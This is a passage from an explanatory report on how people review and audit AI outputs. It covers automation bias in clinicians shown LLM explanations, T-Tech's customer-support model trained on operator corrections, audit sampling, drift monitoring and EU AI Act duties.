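Explanations can raise overall accuracy without helping reviewers spot errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

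Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors, but their results on wrong diagnoses don't support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning probably helped by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often in that format. Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, agreeing with a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and a radiologist could have made the same mistake without the AI.

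According to earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. A claims reviewer may therefore benefit more from a link to the relevant policy clause than from a paragraph of reasoning. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but it loses much of the time the AI was meant to save. Correcting an output should take as little effort as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

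Warnings about particular cases seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT recommendations that were wrong in half the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of the answer. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, and the traffic light would not help with an error that all the models made.

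As a model becomes more accurate, its remaining errors become easier to miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rare. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items, and combining more people's judgements did not help. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output can therefore become more expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the model improves.

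A more accurate model will usually leave fewer errors after review, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 30%, the share of outputs with a missed error drops from 1.5% to 0.7%. In the simulation study *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, reliance on the AI increased only slightly as its accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, while predicted errors fell from 21–41% to 5–9%.

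A company can measure *c* and *f* for its own reviewers by secretly adding outputs to their queue, some with known errors and some known to be correct. This also keeps errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stop looking for them.

### A support desk trained on its staff's corrections

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at T-Tech, the Russian company that had gained nothing from adding its own preferences to a reward model. The system uses staff's corrections both to train a model and to decide when the model can work alone. The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, receives the customer's chat and the contents of the operator's screen as text, then chooses the next action, such as clicking a button, sending a reply or closing the chat.

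T-Tech first recorded operators at work, typically for at least a week, and fine-tuned the model to predict their next action. The model chose the right type of action 79.2% of the time and the exact action 65.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model tested, scored 47.8% and 32.9% with a prompt and no fine-tuning. Borovkov and colleagues conclude that this work requires fine-tuning. But they did not give a general model the company's written procedures, because preparing them would have taken too much work. The comparison therefore shows only that a simple prompt was not enough.

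In the next stage, the model suggested actions to operators. It carried out harmless steps itself, but an operator had to accept or reject every action that sent a message or ended the conversation. Operators accepted 91.7% of suggested transfers and 86.7% of clicks, but only 50.8% of written replies.

When an operator rejected a suggestion, the action they took instead became a new labelled example. The researchers collected a week of these corrections and mixed them with the original logs in different proportions. They tested each mix on ordinary logged actions and on 2,500 cases in which operators had rejected the model's suggestion. These are four of the seven mixes:

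| Logged examples | Corrected examples | Accuracy on logged actions | Accuracy on rejected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.3% | 14.9% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.1% | 20.0% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.5% | 25.7% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.1% | 25.7% |

The largest mix gave the best trade-off. The corrections hardly affected accuracy on ordinary cases and raised it by about 11 points on the rejected ones, but the model still matched the operator's choice in only about a quarter of the rejected cases.

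Many of those mismatches were not errors. The researchers studied 9,370 rejections from four days and estimated that 37.2% of the suggestions were acceptable. Operators had rejected them to make a message more polite, for example, or to run an optional check first. Another 43.2% were mistakes by the model, and 6.9% involved something it could not see or do, such as reading an image.

Preference training on the same feedback lowered the model's accuracy from 76.0% to 70.0% with DPO and to 68.7% with a related method. For this training, Borovkov and colleagues paired each rejected suggestion with the operator's action. They suggest three likely causes for the drop. The pairs came only from cases where an operator had intervened, which are harder than average. Many rejected suggestions had nothing wrong with them. And in many pairs the operator had clicked something where the model had suggested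 a message, so the model could learn to click more often without learning when to click.

The feedback was more useful for training a second model, called a critic, which predicts whether an operator would accept a critical action. The system acts by itself if the critic's score is above a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. In an offline test, the critic had an F1 score of 74.0 out of 100, compared with 71.0 for using the first model's own confidence. T-Tech sets the threshold so that operators would accept a target share, for example 90%, of the actions the system takes by itself. That target applies to single actions, so if a session needs five of them and their errors are independent, operators would accept all five in only 59% of sessions (0.9⁵).

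T-Tech tested the full system in a randomised trial with about 15,500 customers in each group. Over seven days, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, and average operator time per customer fell by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. Sessions counted as automated even if the customer stopped replying, so the 45% may include customers who gave up. Compared with the company's older scripted chatbot, the system saved 16% of operator time. In a third trial, removing the operator's final confirmation cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds. The paper reports this as a 25% reduction, but its averages give 20%.

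Evaluators scored 400 randomly chosen chats a day for quality from 0 to 100, with three people scoring each chat independently. They found no statistically significant difference between the new system and the human operators. A day's sample measures the average score to within about three points, so a small decline could go unnoticed for a while.

### What the feedback leaves out

An accepted suggestion shows only that the reviewer did not object to it. In the example at the start of this section, a log of 10,000 reviewed outputs would contain 350 real corrections, 95 false corrections and 150 errors marked as correct. A model trained on that log would learn those 150 errors as correct answers, and a critic trained on it would learn to approve the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss.

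The number of corrections is also a poor measure of how well the model is doing. If the reviewers get tired and catch only 35% of errors, the number of logged corrections falls from 445 to 270. The model seems to have improved, but it has not changed and more errors are reaching customers.

Automated cases produce no corrections, so once a critic selects which cases run without a person, all new labels come from the cases where its confidence was low. If the model makes a mistake with high confidence, no operator sees it and the correction never enters the training data.

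A company can estimate the error rate of its automated cases by having people check a random sample of them. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a month and automates 45% of them. It audits 300 automated cases and finds nine errors (3%), then audits 300 of the cases that staff reviewed and finds six (2%). Weighting each rate by its group's share of all cases gives an overall error rate of about 2.5% (0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 2).

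*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-aid programme, shows that checking unflagged cases can help more jurisdictions meet their error targets. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their targets if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also carried out ordinary reviews of the other cases.

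### Audits, retraining and new base models

Before auditing a model, a company should decide how many errors will trigger an investigation. Suppose the model's error rate was 5% at release and the company audits 300 random outputs each month. It expects about 15 errors and investigates if it finds 23 or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, or about once every three years. If the rate has doubled to 10%, a single audit will detect the increase about 93% of the time. If it has risen only to 7%, the audit will miss the increase about two times in three, so the company should also look at the trend over several months.

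Like second labellers, the auditors should not see the earlier decision. They also should not know whether a person or the model handled the case.

T-Tech monitors each topic of customer request separately so that the overall average doesn't hide a problem with one topic. It checks daily for screen elements the model has not seen before, and tracks how often operators correct finished sessions and how satisfied customers are. If any measure crosses its limit, automation stops for that topic and operators take over. Their actions become training data. T-Tech retrains both models on recent cases and sets a new threshold before it restarts automation. Topics with too few examples stay under human control. Borovkov and colleagues acknowledge that performance on rare requests can still decline without a visible change in the overall figures.

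Some changes, such as a new product, a new form or a change in the law, call for action before any audit detects a problem. If an insurer changes its refund period from 30 days to 14, every old example that gives the period as 30 days becomes wrong. The insurer has to correct or remove those examples in both the training set and the test set, or the test will count the updated model's correct answers as errors.

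After any change to the model, its instructions, its documents or its threshold, the company should repeat the full set of tests, including those for forgetting and refusals, with some new items. It should also keep the previous version ready in case the new one does worse in use.

When a supplier retires the base model, the company has to adapt a new one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for preview models. A LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so the company can't move it to a new model. The labels, guidelines and test items remain useful, and the company should keep its own copies because suppliers' platforms can close too. OpenAI has scheduled its platform for running tests to close on 30 November 2026. Before retraining, the company should check again whether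 the new base model needs fine-tuning. It also has to set new confidence thresholds and remeasure any AI judge's error rates.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A model that only sorts incoming letters would usually not count as high-risk.

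Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. It must also have suitable procedures for collecting and labelling data and must check for biases.

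Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The trial with trained doctors suggests that awareness alone will not prevent this bias.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life but doesn't give a figure. The provider has to decide what level is appropriate and tell buyers, in the instructions for use, how accurate the system is and how this was measured. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

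These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties on data governance and human oversight are unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments as mostly cosmetic and says they mainly bought time.

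A company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a system, and takes on the provider's duties for it, if it substantially modifies the system or puts it to a high-risk use. An insurer that fine-tunes a general model to price health insurance would therefore have to comply with Articles 10, 14 and 15 itself.

A company is much less likely to become the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations. Hitachi's run on 24 processors for 80 hours used at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a fifth of that lower threshold. A company that exceeded the limit would have duties only for its own modification,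 mainly to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. These duties don't include meeting an accuracy figure either.
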